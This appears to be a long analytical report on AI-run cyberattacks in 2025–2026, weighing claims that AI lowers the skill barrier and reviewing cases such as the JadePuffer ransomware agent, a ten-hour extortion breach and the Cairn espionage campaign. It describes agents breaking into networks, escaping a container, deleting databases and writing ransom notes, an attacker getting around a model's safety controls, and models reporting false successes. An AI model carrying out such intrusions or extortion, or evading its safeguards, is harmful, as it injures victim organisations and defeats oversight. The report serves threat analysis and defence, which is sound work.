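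The military result may be less reassuring than it looks, because a six-hour session may have been too short. In earlier work with no defender, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over the military range completely, compared with 4 hours for the enterprise one. Balassone and colleagues argue that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. But a longer session might have let them try something else, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it worked on Zero Energy for 15 hours.

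The researchers argue that the "entry barrier" to operating like a state hacking group "collapses", because an individual can now run such an agent. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. They gave the attacking agent access to the network, a set of objectives, instructions drawn from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and a framework that specialists had spent years developing. A novice would have to obtain all of these.

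Criminals have an advantage over the researchers because they can choose an easier target. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarizes the NCSC's view that AI reduces the margin for error for organizations that don't do the basics.

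Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound", meaning it doesn't get attackers into networks whose owners keep up with basic security. Since the Zero Energy result in December, it is harder to argue that models can't do this, though attackers may still not have used them to do it.

### What else does an attacker need to know?

Somebody has to build or find the framework, check the model's work, avoid the police and turn the access into money. AI may help with all of these, but a network simulation tests only the hacking.

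The framework used to be the biggest obstacle, but attackers can now get one ready-made. The NCSC says they are using "agentic offensive frameworks" that others developed for legitimate security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Newcomers can therefore skip some of the work that GTG-1002 had to do for itself in 2025, and could do so even if the models had not improved.

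But the NCSC also says that the tools these agents use give the typical attacker no new capability. This is consistent with a lower skill barrier, because an agent can help a beginner a lot by running standard tools that a professional already knows how to use.

AI can also handle the planning and negotiating side of extortion. In the "vibe hacking" case that Anthropic described in August 2025, a criminal labeled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude surveyed networks, collected credentials and helped break in. It also helped decide which data to take, analyzed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

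GTG-2002 fits Unit 42's January claim about criminals better than the September attack does, because the attacker wanted money and appears to have worked alone. But the attacker gave Claude a standing file of preferred attack methods, so they were probably not a beginner. Anthropic presented the case as one person having the effect of a whole team, which is much stronger evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill.

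The drunk extortionist in Unit 42's "vibe extortion" case is closer to the novice in the argument. Unit 42 judged that the model had "supplied the coherence" that the threat otherwise lacked. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the researchers as writing that AI hadn't made the attacker smarter but "made them look professional enough to be dangerous".

In this case, AI made it easier to threaten a company but not to break into one. The attacker could use the model to write a credible demand without having that skill, but the model did not give them the ability to carry out a technically serious attack. A credible demand still matters, because victims decide whether to pay partly by judging how serious the threat is.

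Even people who use AI well still have trouble staying hidden. Nick Biasini and his colleagues at Cisco Talos were able to collect records of attackers' conversations with AI because the attackers had left them where others could find them. The programs they used, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini, store these records on the user's machine. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026) sorts the activity into writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities to report or collect a reward for.

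Unit 42 concludes that what attackers get out of AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Novices made malicious programs that worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Skilled users pushed the models into producing sophisticated tools. In one case, a model objected to helping the operator of a denial-of-service attack (one that floods a website with traffic), but the tools for the attack were already finished.

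The logs are unusually direct evidence because they contain what the attackers asked for. But they overrepresent careless attackers, since careful ones delete such records or never leave them on a machine that Talos can reach. Biasini and colleagues chose their cases to cover the range of what they found, so we can't use the cases to estimate how common successful novices are.

VoidLink shows what a skilled person can do with AI. It is a set of malicious tools for Linux and cloud servers, with more than 30 modules for use after a break-in. One developer made it with a commercial AI programming tool, producing 88,000 lines of code in under a week. The security company Check Point first thought an engineering team had spent several months on it, and estimates that such a project would traditionally take about 30 weeks.

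The developer planned the work in detail and directed three groups of AI agents, as professional programmers were doing with the same kind of tool. Check Point attributes the result to "real domain expertise and disciplined workflows". Lines of code are a poor measure of quality, and the 30 weeks is an estimate, but even a much smaller gain would be large. The gain is still mainly in speed, because an experienced developer could presumably have written something similar without AI, given enough time.

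By contrast, Check Point found that most people on criminal forums typed lists of the malware they wanted into a model and then struggled with poor or invented results. It also warned that AI leaves no traces in finished code, and that analysts learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer made an unrelated security mistake. Skilled attackers are harder to find on open forums, so the visible evidence probably understates how much AI helps them.

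### Skill and risk among 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has better data on ordinary attackers than anyone who has to rely on criminal forums or attackers' mistakes. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, summarized each one's activity, and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

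They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat the person poses, which includes their intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 are for the actual or potential impact.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link the rise to more people, including those of low and middling skill, using Claude inside networks they had already entered. They conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without needing more skill. If that is right, it is the best field evidence for Unit 42's claim, and about ten months of that evidence come from before Unit 42 published its analysis.

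Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from better detection of activity inside networks. The accounts were also selected from those Anthropic banned, so they can't show how common such attackers are among all criminals, or even among criminals who use Claude.

Most of the attackers in the study still used AI mainly for preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and lateral movement was the strongest predictor of risk among the techniques.

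Technical skill predicted risk poorly. The risk score included skill, so the researchers removed it and compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill was associated with about 8% of the variation in risk. The number of techniques an account used did no better, with a correlation of 0.27.

This doesn't contradict Talos's conclusion that skill still matters. Biasini and colleagues looked at how good the attackers' results were, whereas the risk score measures how much a case should concern defenders. Guru and colleagues state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

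According to the version on Anthropic's red team site, the score is the sum of its three parts rather than their product, so that a case still earns points when one part is missing. An inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous program gets a substantial score despite having no harmful intent, and so does a criminal who writes working malware that nobody has used. A novice who asks Claude to move through a company's network could therefore score highly and still fail.

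Random error and selection might also have made the correlation too low. Claude graded each person's skill from their instructions and use of tools, and random errors in those grades would weaken the correlation. Unskilled people who made only a few clumsy requests might not have drawn enough attention to enter the dataset, which would leave only the unusually ambitious ones.

The study does support the more limited conclusion that, among people Anthropic caught, those with little skill were attempting some of the same dangerous things as those with a lot. This is a change in who attempts such things, but Talos's logs are a reason to doubt that people with little skill now also succeed at them.

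### How well does Unit 42's case hold up?

Unit 42's best-known example is a poor one for the argument that AI removes the skill barrier, because GTG-1002 was skilled and well resourced. A supporter could answer that somebody has to build a framework only once. Others can copy the idea after one group shows that it works, and they don't even need to understand a framework that somebody has published. The NCSC's account of attackers adopting professional testing frameworks suggests that this is happening. But that evidence is from late 2026, and it doesn't make the September 2025 attack a better example for a claim published in January 2026.

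Unit 42 also weakened its own position in its February 2026 report, which stated that AI is not an attacker's "easy button", although it is "a massive friction reducer". That is compatible with the claim that attacks take less skill than they did, but it contradicts the stronger idea that anybody can now run a large automated campaign, which readers might easily take from the January analysis.

Judgements about how much AI helps attackers can go out of date within months. The February report described attacks in 2025, and the strongest argument against it comes from later tests. Between January and December 2026, models went from finishing none of AISI's ranges to reliably breaking into a hardened one for a few hundred dollars. RAND's challenges were at first too hard for most people using a chatbot, but later took an agent less than an hour.

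Authorities have observed a less dramatic change. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, all of which apply to people who already know what they are doing. The smaller change could mean that novices are slow to adopt agents, that companies' safeguards stop many of them, that they try and fail unnoticed, or that investigators can't tell a novice with a good agent from a competent attacker.

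Unit 42 was therefore right in January 2026 that some parts of an attack took less skill, particularly writing phishing messages, simple scripts and extortion demands. Its claim about whole intrusions was closer to a good forecast than a description of what AI could already do. The best trial from that period found no clear benefit for novices, and no model could yet complete the attack on AISI's simulated company without human help.

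By December, most of the remaining doubt was about what novices could do with AI. RAND gave novices chatbots, but a researcher supervised its agent. The strongest models AISI tested had no safeguards and faced no defenders. A trial in which novices used a current commercial agent, with its safeguards on, against security staff would test Unit 42's claim much more directly.

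## Which AI-run attacks have been documented since?

Security companies have described several attacks from 2026 in which an AI agent did most of the technical work against real organizations. The most detailed accounts cover three attackers: a ransomware operator that the company Sysdig calls JadePuffer, an extortionist who broke into a company in under ten hours, and a suspected Chinese espionage group that used a framework called Cairn. Unit 42 investigated the second and third itself, whereas the main example in its January analysis came from Anthropic. The first two attackers were criminals, the kind of attacker the January analysis covered.

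### JadePuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig believes is the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from start to finish. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells cloud security, and published the report on 1 July 2026.

The attack began on a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The server had a flaw that let outsiders run code on it without logging in, and the US cybersecurity agency had listed that flaw as actively exploited more than a year earlier. Langflow servers are attractive to attackers because they often hold keys to paid AI services and cloud accounts. The agent searched for those keys, as well as database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database and took more credentials from a file store that still had its default password. It also set the server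 to contact the attacker's machine every half hour.

The real target was a separate database server, which the agent entered with an administrator's password. Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. There, the agent took over the service that stores settings for the victim's other programs. It encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. The agent had written a comment in its code that the data had already been backed up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

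The attack failed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once without saving or sending it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. Victims are less likely to pay if they learn that payment is useless, though an extortionist who never meant to return anything wouldn't need the key.

Clark gives four reasons for believing a model was in control. The code was full of commentary, including remarks on which databases would bring the best return, and people rarely annotate code they will use only once. The agent corrected its own failures very quickly. It read text that somebody had planted on the server and acted on what the text meant. Finally, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is the standard example in Bitcoin's documentation.

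The speed is the most convincing of these. At one point the agent created an administrator account but could not log in to it. Thirty-one seconds later it sent 15 lines of code that fixed the fault, and 11 seconds after that it logged in. The commentary by itself shows only that a model wrote the code, which a person could have pasted in from a chatbot. But a person would struggle to read an error, get a fix and send it in half a minute, and Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code from the operation.

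The Bitcoin address belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. The operator may control this wallet, or the model may have copied the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Sysdig could not tell which, because it never saw the agent's instructions or settings. It also did not identify the model.

Clark refers to planted text and to a stolen file that stayed "inside the jail", which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy set up to watch attackers, though the report doesn't call it one. A decoy would explain how Sysdig could record so much, and would mean that the database server was the only real victim.

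### How much of JadePuffer was human?

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported that the agent planned and carried out the whole attack with no human at the keyboard. Later coverage described more human involvement. Silicon Canals, relaying a TechCrunch report, writes that a person set up the operation, chose the target, and provided the credentials and the servers that controlled the attack. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* makes a similar correction, based on Clark's interview with CyberScoop.

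Both versions can be true, because somebody prepared the attack but nobody may have typed while it ran. People also prepared the September 2025 attack by choosing the targets and building the framework. In that case, however, Anthropic could see operators approving the major steps, while Sysdig saw no such approvals and could not have seen any given on the attacker's side.

The supplied password apparently gave the agent administrator access from the start on the server that mattered. Getting into a target is usually one of the harder parts of an attack, so the password is more important than the phrase "no human at the keyboard". The agent did break into the Langflow server without help, but through a well-known flaw.

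Clark concludes that the skill needed to run ransomware has "dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". In *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026), Heath Renfrow of the recovery company Fenix24 draws a different lesson, that defenders lose time when an agent does several hours of expert work in minutes. The logs support Renfrow's claim about speed much better than Clark's claim about who can attack, because they record how fast the agent worked but not the operator's background.

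Some signs suggest that the operator was a novice. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thought the attack looked distinctly unskilled because nobody had stored the keys. (Walton also said there was no Bitcoin address, which is wrong.) If Walton is right, JadePuffer is the closest case so far to the attacker in Unit 42's claim, somebody with little skill whose agent could get through a network and destroy a database, although the attacker couldn't run the extortion properly. However, an expert who left the agent unsupervised might also have lost the key.

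Brandefense, another security company, points out that the whole account comes from one company and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it. That was also true of Anthropic's account in 2025. Sysdig did publish indicators of compromise, which other defenders can use to look for the same attacker in their own records.

### JadePuffer's second attack

Sysdig reported on 20 July that JadePuffer had returned within weeks, re-entering the same Langflow server through the same flaw (Mascellino, 2026, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*). This time it brought a purpose-built program, ENCFORGE, that encrypts about 180 types of file used in AI development, including trained models and their training data.

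The first attempt to deliver the program failed because Langflow was running in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine. JadePuffer went through six scripts in 5 minutes and 24 seconds until one got ENCFORGE out of the container and ran it on the machine itself.

ENCFORGE handles keys in a standard way, so anyone with the matching private key can unlock the files. Its maker seems to have noticed what went wrong the first time. The program also has a setting for adding file types in later campaigns, so its maker intended to reuse it. This doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the program, but the agent did not improvise it during the attack.

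Sysdig estimates that a company could spend $75,000 to $500,000 retraining a lost model, but that is not an estimate of the losses from this attack. The Langflow server was still open to the same flaw after the first attack, which also suggests it was a decoy. If it was, the second attack may have done no damage.

Sysdig linked the two attacks because both gave the same contact address for paying the ransom. Sysdig had published that address on 1 July, so an imitator could have copied it, but an imitator would also have had to find the same server. Clark had left open whether the model made up the contact details in the first ransom note. The address appeared again inside a separately built program, so it probably came from the operator.

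### A company breached in under ten hours

In the attack that Cruz and colleagues investigated, a person directed several agents and demanded a ransom. The attacker got in through a public interface to a company's software and used an agent to map the systems behind it. The agents then searched the company's source code and obtained credentials with the highest level of access. They started unauthorized runs of the system that builds and releases the company's software, and took the master keys to its cloud AI services.

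All this took less than ten hours and used more than 50 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic's researchers counted 30 techniques for the group behind the September 2025 attack. The two counts don't show that this attacker was more sophisticated, because analysts can divide the same activity differently.

Unit 42 says a comparable result would normally take several teams of professional testers, working together, about two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour days, the attacker, who took ten hours, was about eight times as fast. The saving in labour would be larger, because one person seems to have done the work of several teams. The two-week figure is an expert's guess, like Anthropic's comparison with a ten-person team. The ten-hour figure is better established, because investigators can usually date an intruder's actions from the victim's records.

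The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security, covering dozens of weaknesses it had exploited, and left the report for the victim. Such a report makes a threat more credible because it proves the attacker broke in. Unlike the drunk extortionist in Unit 42's February report, this attacker backed a polished threat with a serious break-in.

Some of the evidence for AI use came from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that they had used frontier models (the most capable available) and agent frameworks made for attacks. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened company is more likely to pay. But Unit 42 also found calls to several AI agents running in parallel, and structured text files that passed information between agents and between sessions. It judged with high confidence that a model had written the attacker's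 custom scripts, based on how their user interfaces looked.

Cruz and colleagues do not name the models. If the models were commercial, the companies that run them may have records of the attack, as Anthropic did in 2025, and could use them to establish how much the human did. Without that information, the operator's skill is hard to judge. The attack needed no previously unknown flaw and, in Unit 42's view, no elite methods. But someone ran several agents at once against a company with multiple layers of defence, and then negotiated with professional responders.

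### Other cases from July to November

Unit 42 has learned about some attackers because they were careless. In July 2026 it reported on an operator whose exposed server revealed his instructions to DeepSeek. On 3 September it described attackers who used AI to steal data from organizations in Latin America. Defenders were able to disrupt that operation because the attackers made basic mistakes in hiding it.

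*AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) described AI-assisted spies who broke into government servers with custom malware and web shells, small programs that leave a way back into a web server. The September 2025 group, by contrast, had relied mostly on standard tools.

Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), published on 21 October, is closer to the subject of the January analysis. It describes one attacker who got around a model's safety controls and used AI to coordinate credential theft, plan telephone fraud and take data from databases. Unit 42 tagged the report with DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, an AI agent. A criminal can try several ways of making money from the same access, and a model with a little knowledge of each can help with that. This case included some fraud planning with AI and some intrusion run by AI, which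 is a much bigger step.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 24 November 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools, as in 2025, and left distinctive traces.

### The Cairn campaign

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, describes the case most like the September 2025 attack. According to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September, and gained access or retrieved data at 10 of those organizations.

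Seven targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign and tried to break into 19 organizations within two weeks.

Cairn is an open-source framework for authorized security testing. The operator gives it a target and a goal, and in this campaign often typed little more than a domain name and one line. Like other agent frameworks, Cairn then runs the model in a loop. It records the result of each action as a new fact and continues until the model judges that it has reached the goal, the model runs out of options, or the operator stops it. Some operations took 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours.

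The attackers used open-weight models from two Chinese companies. They used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 for 13 of the 25 operations. For the other 12 they used two versions of DeepSeek V4, choosing Flash eight times and Pro four times. They seem to have compared the models as they went and tried Pro on targets they had failed to breach with Flash. Neither company's models refused the work.

Besides typing one-line goals, the operators chose the targets, sometimes supplied earlier research and could step in during an operation, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). For one semiconductor equipment supplier, the task included the addresses of its remote-access systems and shared passwords for several sites. Somebody had collected these beforehand, perhaps with AI. The attackers had also modified Cairn and added a package of attack skills that the public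 version lacks.

The results varied a lot. At a semiconductor company, the attackers guessed a password, created administrator accounts and gained lasting access. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records and to the scrambled passwords of staff. A registration page connected with a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government addresses. All three count towards the 10, though reading records through a badly designed web page gives an attacker much less access than controlling a company's production system.

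The oddest result was at an industry standards body, where the attackers obtained dozens of working credentials and overwrote the document for a ballot in progress. Spies generally avoid changes that people will notice. The agent may have picked a live file to test whether it could write to the storage. If so, delegating the work saved the operator time but risked exposing the operation.

Cairn records the model's findings as fact, so a false success like those Claude reported in 2025 could mislead the operator, and later the investigators who rely on the logs. EconoTimes adds that Unit 42's findings don't establish that the attackers copied every record they reached, and that Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target. The campaign reached 10 of at least 19 organizations, but this doesn't mean that 10 of the 25 operations succeeded.

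Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that this was intelligence collection connected to China. It based that conclusion on the Chinese-language instructions, the Chinese models and the choice of targets, but said the evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved. The Chinese models are weak evidence, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The targets are better evidence, though the teachers' union fits that conclusion less well than the semiconductor companies do. Anthropic was more confident about the September 2025 group, but it withheld some of its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether its case was stronger.

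The attackers used only familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, exposed cloud interfaces and old, unpatched flaws. Unit 42 believes AI raised the volume of the attacks but not their complexity. Its executive Andy Piazza made the same point in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026), saying that tools like Cairn let attackers "hit more targets faster".

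### The traces that agents leave

Investigators recognized the agents in these cases from evidence on the victims' systems and in the attackers' own records. The evidence on the victims' systems included code with explanatory comments, corrections that arrived within seconds, and the 80-page report. The attackers' records included Cairn's logs and the instructions to DeepSeek on the exposed server.

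Clark thinks the comments give defenders a new advantage, because the agent writes down what it is trying to do. A defender who finds a note ranking databases by value knows at once what the intruder wants. This advantage may not last, since an attacker can remove the comments before the code reaches the victim.

Speed is harder to hide, because an agent that waits several minutes between actions looks more like a person but takes longer, which gives defenders more time to notice it. An attacker working on 19 organizations at once might accept the delays, because they overlap. Speed alone doesn't identify a language model, since ordinary scripts are also fast. JadePuffer differed from an ordinary script because each quick correction fitted the particular error.

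Agents that work for many hours also need the framework to save notes on what earlier sessions found, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time. Claude kept such notes in the September 2025 attack, Cairn's log serves the same purpose, and Unit 42 found similar files in the ten-hour breach. These files are probably the most useful evidence for investigators, because they can show both what the operator asked for and what the agent did. But attackers can keep them on their own machines, where investigators will see them only if somebody makes a mistake or seizes the server.

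The evidence of AI use is stronger in some cases than in others. JadePuffer would probably rate as "likely" on the scale that Mehta and colleagues used for incident reports, because Sysdig inferred the model's involvement from the attacker's behaviour. Cairn's records list the model for each operation and are nearly as direct as Anthropic's logs. They are more useful in one respect, because they cover models whose developers have published nothing comparable about the campaign.

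### Comparison with the September 2025 attack

| | September 2025 | JadePuffer | Ten-hour breach | Cairn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Espionage | Extortion | Extortion | Probably espionage |
| Model | Claude | Unknown | Several frontier models, not named | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 |
| Framework | Built by the group | Unknown | Made for attacks, according to the attacker | Public framework, modified |
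| Known human role | Chose targets, approved major steps | Chose the target, supplied servers and a password | Directed agents, negotiated | Chose targets and goals, supplied some research |
| Targets | About 30 | One main target, then a return to the first server | One | At least 19 |
| Result | About four lost data | Data destroyed, key lost | Extensive access | Access or data at 10 |

The 2026 agents seem to have needed less supervision. In 2025, operators stepped in several times in each attack and worked mostly during office hours. One Cairn operation lasted more than 50 hours, so it must have run through at least two nights unless the operator paused it. The cases don't show how much of this change in how attackers use agents comes from better models. The Cairn group may have been more willing to let an agent run unattended, which may be why the ballot was overwritten.

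The September 2025 and Cairn campaigns are the easiest to compare on success, because investigators could see the failures in both. The attackers obtained something from about 13% of the targets in 2025 and up to 53% in 2026. Much of this gap could come from how the two companies counted. Anthropic counted confirmed intrusions, while Unit 42 included unauthorized data retrieval, such as from the exposed registration page. The targets also differed, and a human rights group or a union probably has weaker defences than a large technology company or a government agency.

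The choice of models has changed more clearly. The September 2025 group depended on Claude, while the Cairn group used models that it could have run on its own servers. The Cairn campaign is the best evidence so far that an attack on this scale doesn't require a closed American model. The Cairn group may instead have rented access from a provider, which could then have seen the requests.

These cases also make modified models look less important than they did in Unit 42's January analysis. The Cairn attackers customized the framework but apparently used the models unmodified. In the October fraud case, the attacker got around a model's safety controls, as the September 2025 group had done with Claude.

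Both extortion cases happened after Unit 42's January analysis of criminal AI use, and they support different parts of it. In the ten-hour breach, a criminal used agents to get deep into a company, but there was one victim and the attacker seems to have been competent. JadePuffer may have been the work of a novice, but it also had one main target, and the attacker lost the key. The best 2026 example of a large automated campaign with a detailed public account is again a suspected state-linked espionage operation.

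## How common are AI-run attacks, and how much harm do they do?

No reliable count of AI-run attacks exists. Security companies publish totals, but these cover incidents of every kind, malicious files, or banned accounts on one company's model. The attacks described in 2026 show that agents can break into real organizations, but they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because companies write up the cases they find remarkable and rarely mention how many ordinary ones they handled over the same period.

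Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases, from organizations with fewer than 50 staff to those with more than 100,000, but it doesn't give the number of cases in which the attacker used AI. Unit 42 wrote that in 2025 attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely, but it supported this with examples rather than a count.

Some of Unit 42's examples are weak evidence of AI use. In one ransomware case, investigators recovered scripts with unusually thorough comments, and in one negotiation the extortionist's replies were suspiciously uniform in tone and timing. Unit 42 called both consistent with AI, but a careful programmer could have written the scripts, and a gang with standard replies could have sent the messages. In the best example, an insider used their employer's AI assistant to research internal systems, write a script for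 a denial-of-service attack and fix its errors. Forensic analysts could establish what the insider had asked for, presumably because the employer had the records.

### From 285 minutes to 72

Unit 42's most widely repeated statistic was that the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 went from the first break-in to confirmed data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The median intrusion took two days, 40 times as long as the 72 minutes.

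The share of intrusions that reached data theft in under an hour changed much less, from 19% to 22%. The two results are consistent. If 100 thefts from each year were ranked from fastest to slowest, the 25th would have taken 285 minutes in 2024 and 72 minutes in 2025. But 19 of the 2024 thefts would have taken less than an hour, so the number completed within 72 minutes rose by at most six, from at least 19 to 25.

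These numbers could reflect a fourfold speed-up of every attack or a change in a handful of cases near the 25th place. Separate medians for 2024 and 2025 would help show which occurred, but Unit 42 gives only one median, for the whole dataset.

The cases ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. If the times came from the same cases, the "2025" figure covers only the first nine months of that year. The period ended about two weeks after Anthropic detected the September attack, so the agents that Unit 42 investigated in 2026 can't explain why the quickest thieves got faster.

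Press coverage left out some of this. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* gives 72 minutes as the time for attacks in general and attributes the change to AI. The headline also implies that the 72 minutes lead up to the breach, but Unit 42 measured from when the attacker was already inside.

### Did AI make the attackers faster?

Palo Alto Networks encouraged that reading. Its press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), described attackers using AI throughout their operations, "accelerating attack speeds by 4x over the past year". But it said further down that the 72 minutes applied to the fastest attacks.

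The full report links AI to faster data theft less directly. Unit 42 had simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes, and it wrote that its real cases reflected "this acceleration". The simulation is evidence that AI can make a theft quick. Unit 42 didn't publish a comparison between attackers who used AI and similar attackers who didn't, which it would need to show that AI made the real thefts faster. It also acknowledged that it can't see much of the relevant activity, because it happens on the attackers' own machines.

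The share of cases involving data from online business software also rose, from 18% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. A thief who logs in to a company's online customer database with a stolen password can start copying it almost at once, with or without AI. The choice of cases may also have affected the result. Unit 42 says it emphasized cases that reveal emerging trends, and that its clients have tended to be larger organizations with more mature security.

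Attackers were also getting faster before they had much help from AI. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report*, attackers took data in under five hours in a quarter of the 2024 incidents, three times as fast as in 2021. That puts the 2021 figure at roughly 14 hours, before ChatGPT existed. The later fall in this time was steeper, as one would expect if AI was helping, but the measure is so sensitive to a few cases that the steepness isn't strong evidence. AI probably contributed to the speed-up, but these figures don't show whether it contributed most of it.

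### Twelve malware samples out of 405

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), Unit 42's survey of malicious software, seems to give a more direct answer. It reported that 12 of 405 samples turned up on customers' computers. The rest, about 97%, existed only in sandboxes, which are isolated machines for testing suspicious programs, and on VirusTotal, a public service that scans files anyone uploads.

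But McBroom started with files that had some link to AI and then checked which had reached a customer. So 3% is the share of these known samples that did, not the share of attacks or malware that uses AI. It also doesn't measure how widely each sample spread, since one could turn up on a single computer or on thousands.

The survey also used a broad definition, including any sample that used AI "in some capacity", from programs that only impersonate an AI brand to ones in which a model chooses the next action. A fake ChatGPT installer that steals passwords, for example, could be made and run without AI. If some of the 12 were of that kind, even fewer programs that actually involved AI reached customers.

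The survey also leaves out a great deal of criminal AI use. Its collection would not include AI-written code that nobody recognized as such. An agent that breaks in with ordinary tools, as agents mostly did in the September 2025 attack and the Cairn campaign, may leave no AI malware behind. Unit 42 could therefore have found none of the 405 samples on its customers' machines even if agents had attacked those machines every day for a year.

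SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) treats the 12 samples as evidence of how often AI malware succeeds. The survey can't support that conclusion without the same figure for ordinary malware. Researchers and security testers also upload many conventional samples, and if only 3% of those reach protected machines, AI malware is no less successful.

McBroom also concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". This seems right for most of the collection, but there are exceptions, such as HONESTCUE, a malware family that Google found in September 2025. While running, HONESTCUE requests part of its code from Google's Gemini model (Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)). Google thought one person or a small group with modest skills had made it and was probably still testing it. That fits McBroom's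 finding that most AI malware is still experimental.

### Google's assessment, February to November

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI. In the February edition, which covered the last quarter of 2025, the group said it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". As for criminals, the group had found a tool advertised as a way to create autonomous agents, but had no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities in real attacks.

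Anthropic had disclosed the September 2025 attack three months earlier. Google didn't explain the discrepancy, but it was probably reporting what it had seen itself, which was mainly misuse of Gemini and wouldn't include a group that used Claude.

Google had seen people using a model as an assistant. One Chinese group consulted Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Another posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyze test results against specific American targets. A third group, which Google could not attribute to anyone, used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. This case is unusually informative because Google could connect a request to the model with an attack that followed.

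The tone had changed by 8 September, when Google gave that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) the subtitle "From Prompting to Autonomy". In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. On 30 October, Google and its incident response company Mandiant published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), with advice for organizations facing "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent frameworks made for security testing.

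Then, on 16 November, Google announced in the title of its next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The threshold is attackers' shift from typing basic prompts to running frameworks in which several agents work together. A handful of groups could make that shift without such attacks becoming common.

Attackers' behaviour does seem to have changed. In February, Google knew of an advertisement, and by the end of October, attackers were using agent frameworks in enough intrusions for Mandiant to write instructions for dealing with them. The British NCSC and Unit 42 described attackers adopting professional testing frameworks at about the same time. But Google had also widened its scope, presenting the September and November reports as covering Gemini "and other non-Google tools", so it may have noticed some activity it would have missed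 a year earlier.

### Unit 42's assessment over the summer

Unit 42's spokespeople, at least, changed their minds faster. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an interview with two of its threat intelligence managers, Andy Piazza said that the "nascent" AI campaigns looked more prominent in the media than they were. He blamed this partly on a market eager for signs of AI's impact. He had seen no meaningful shift in what attackers could do.

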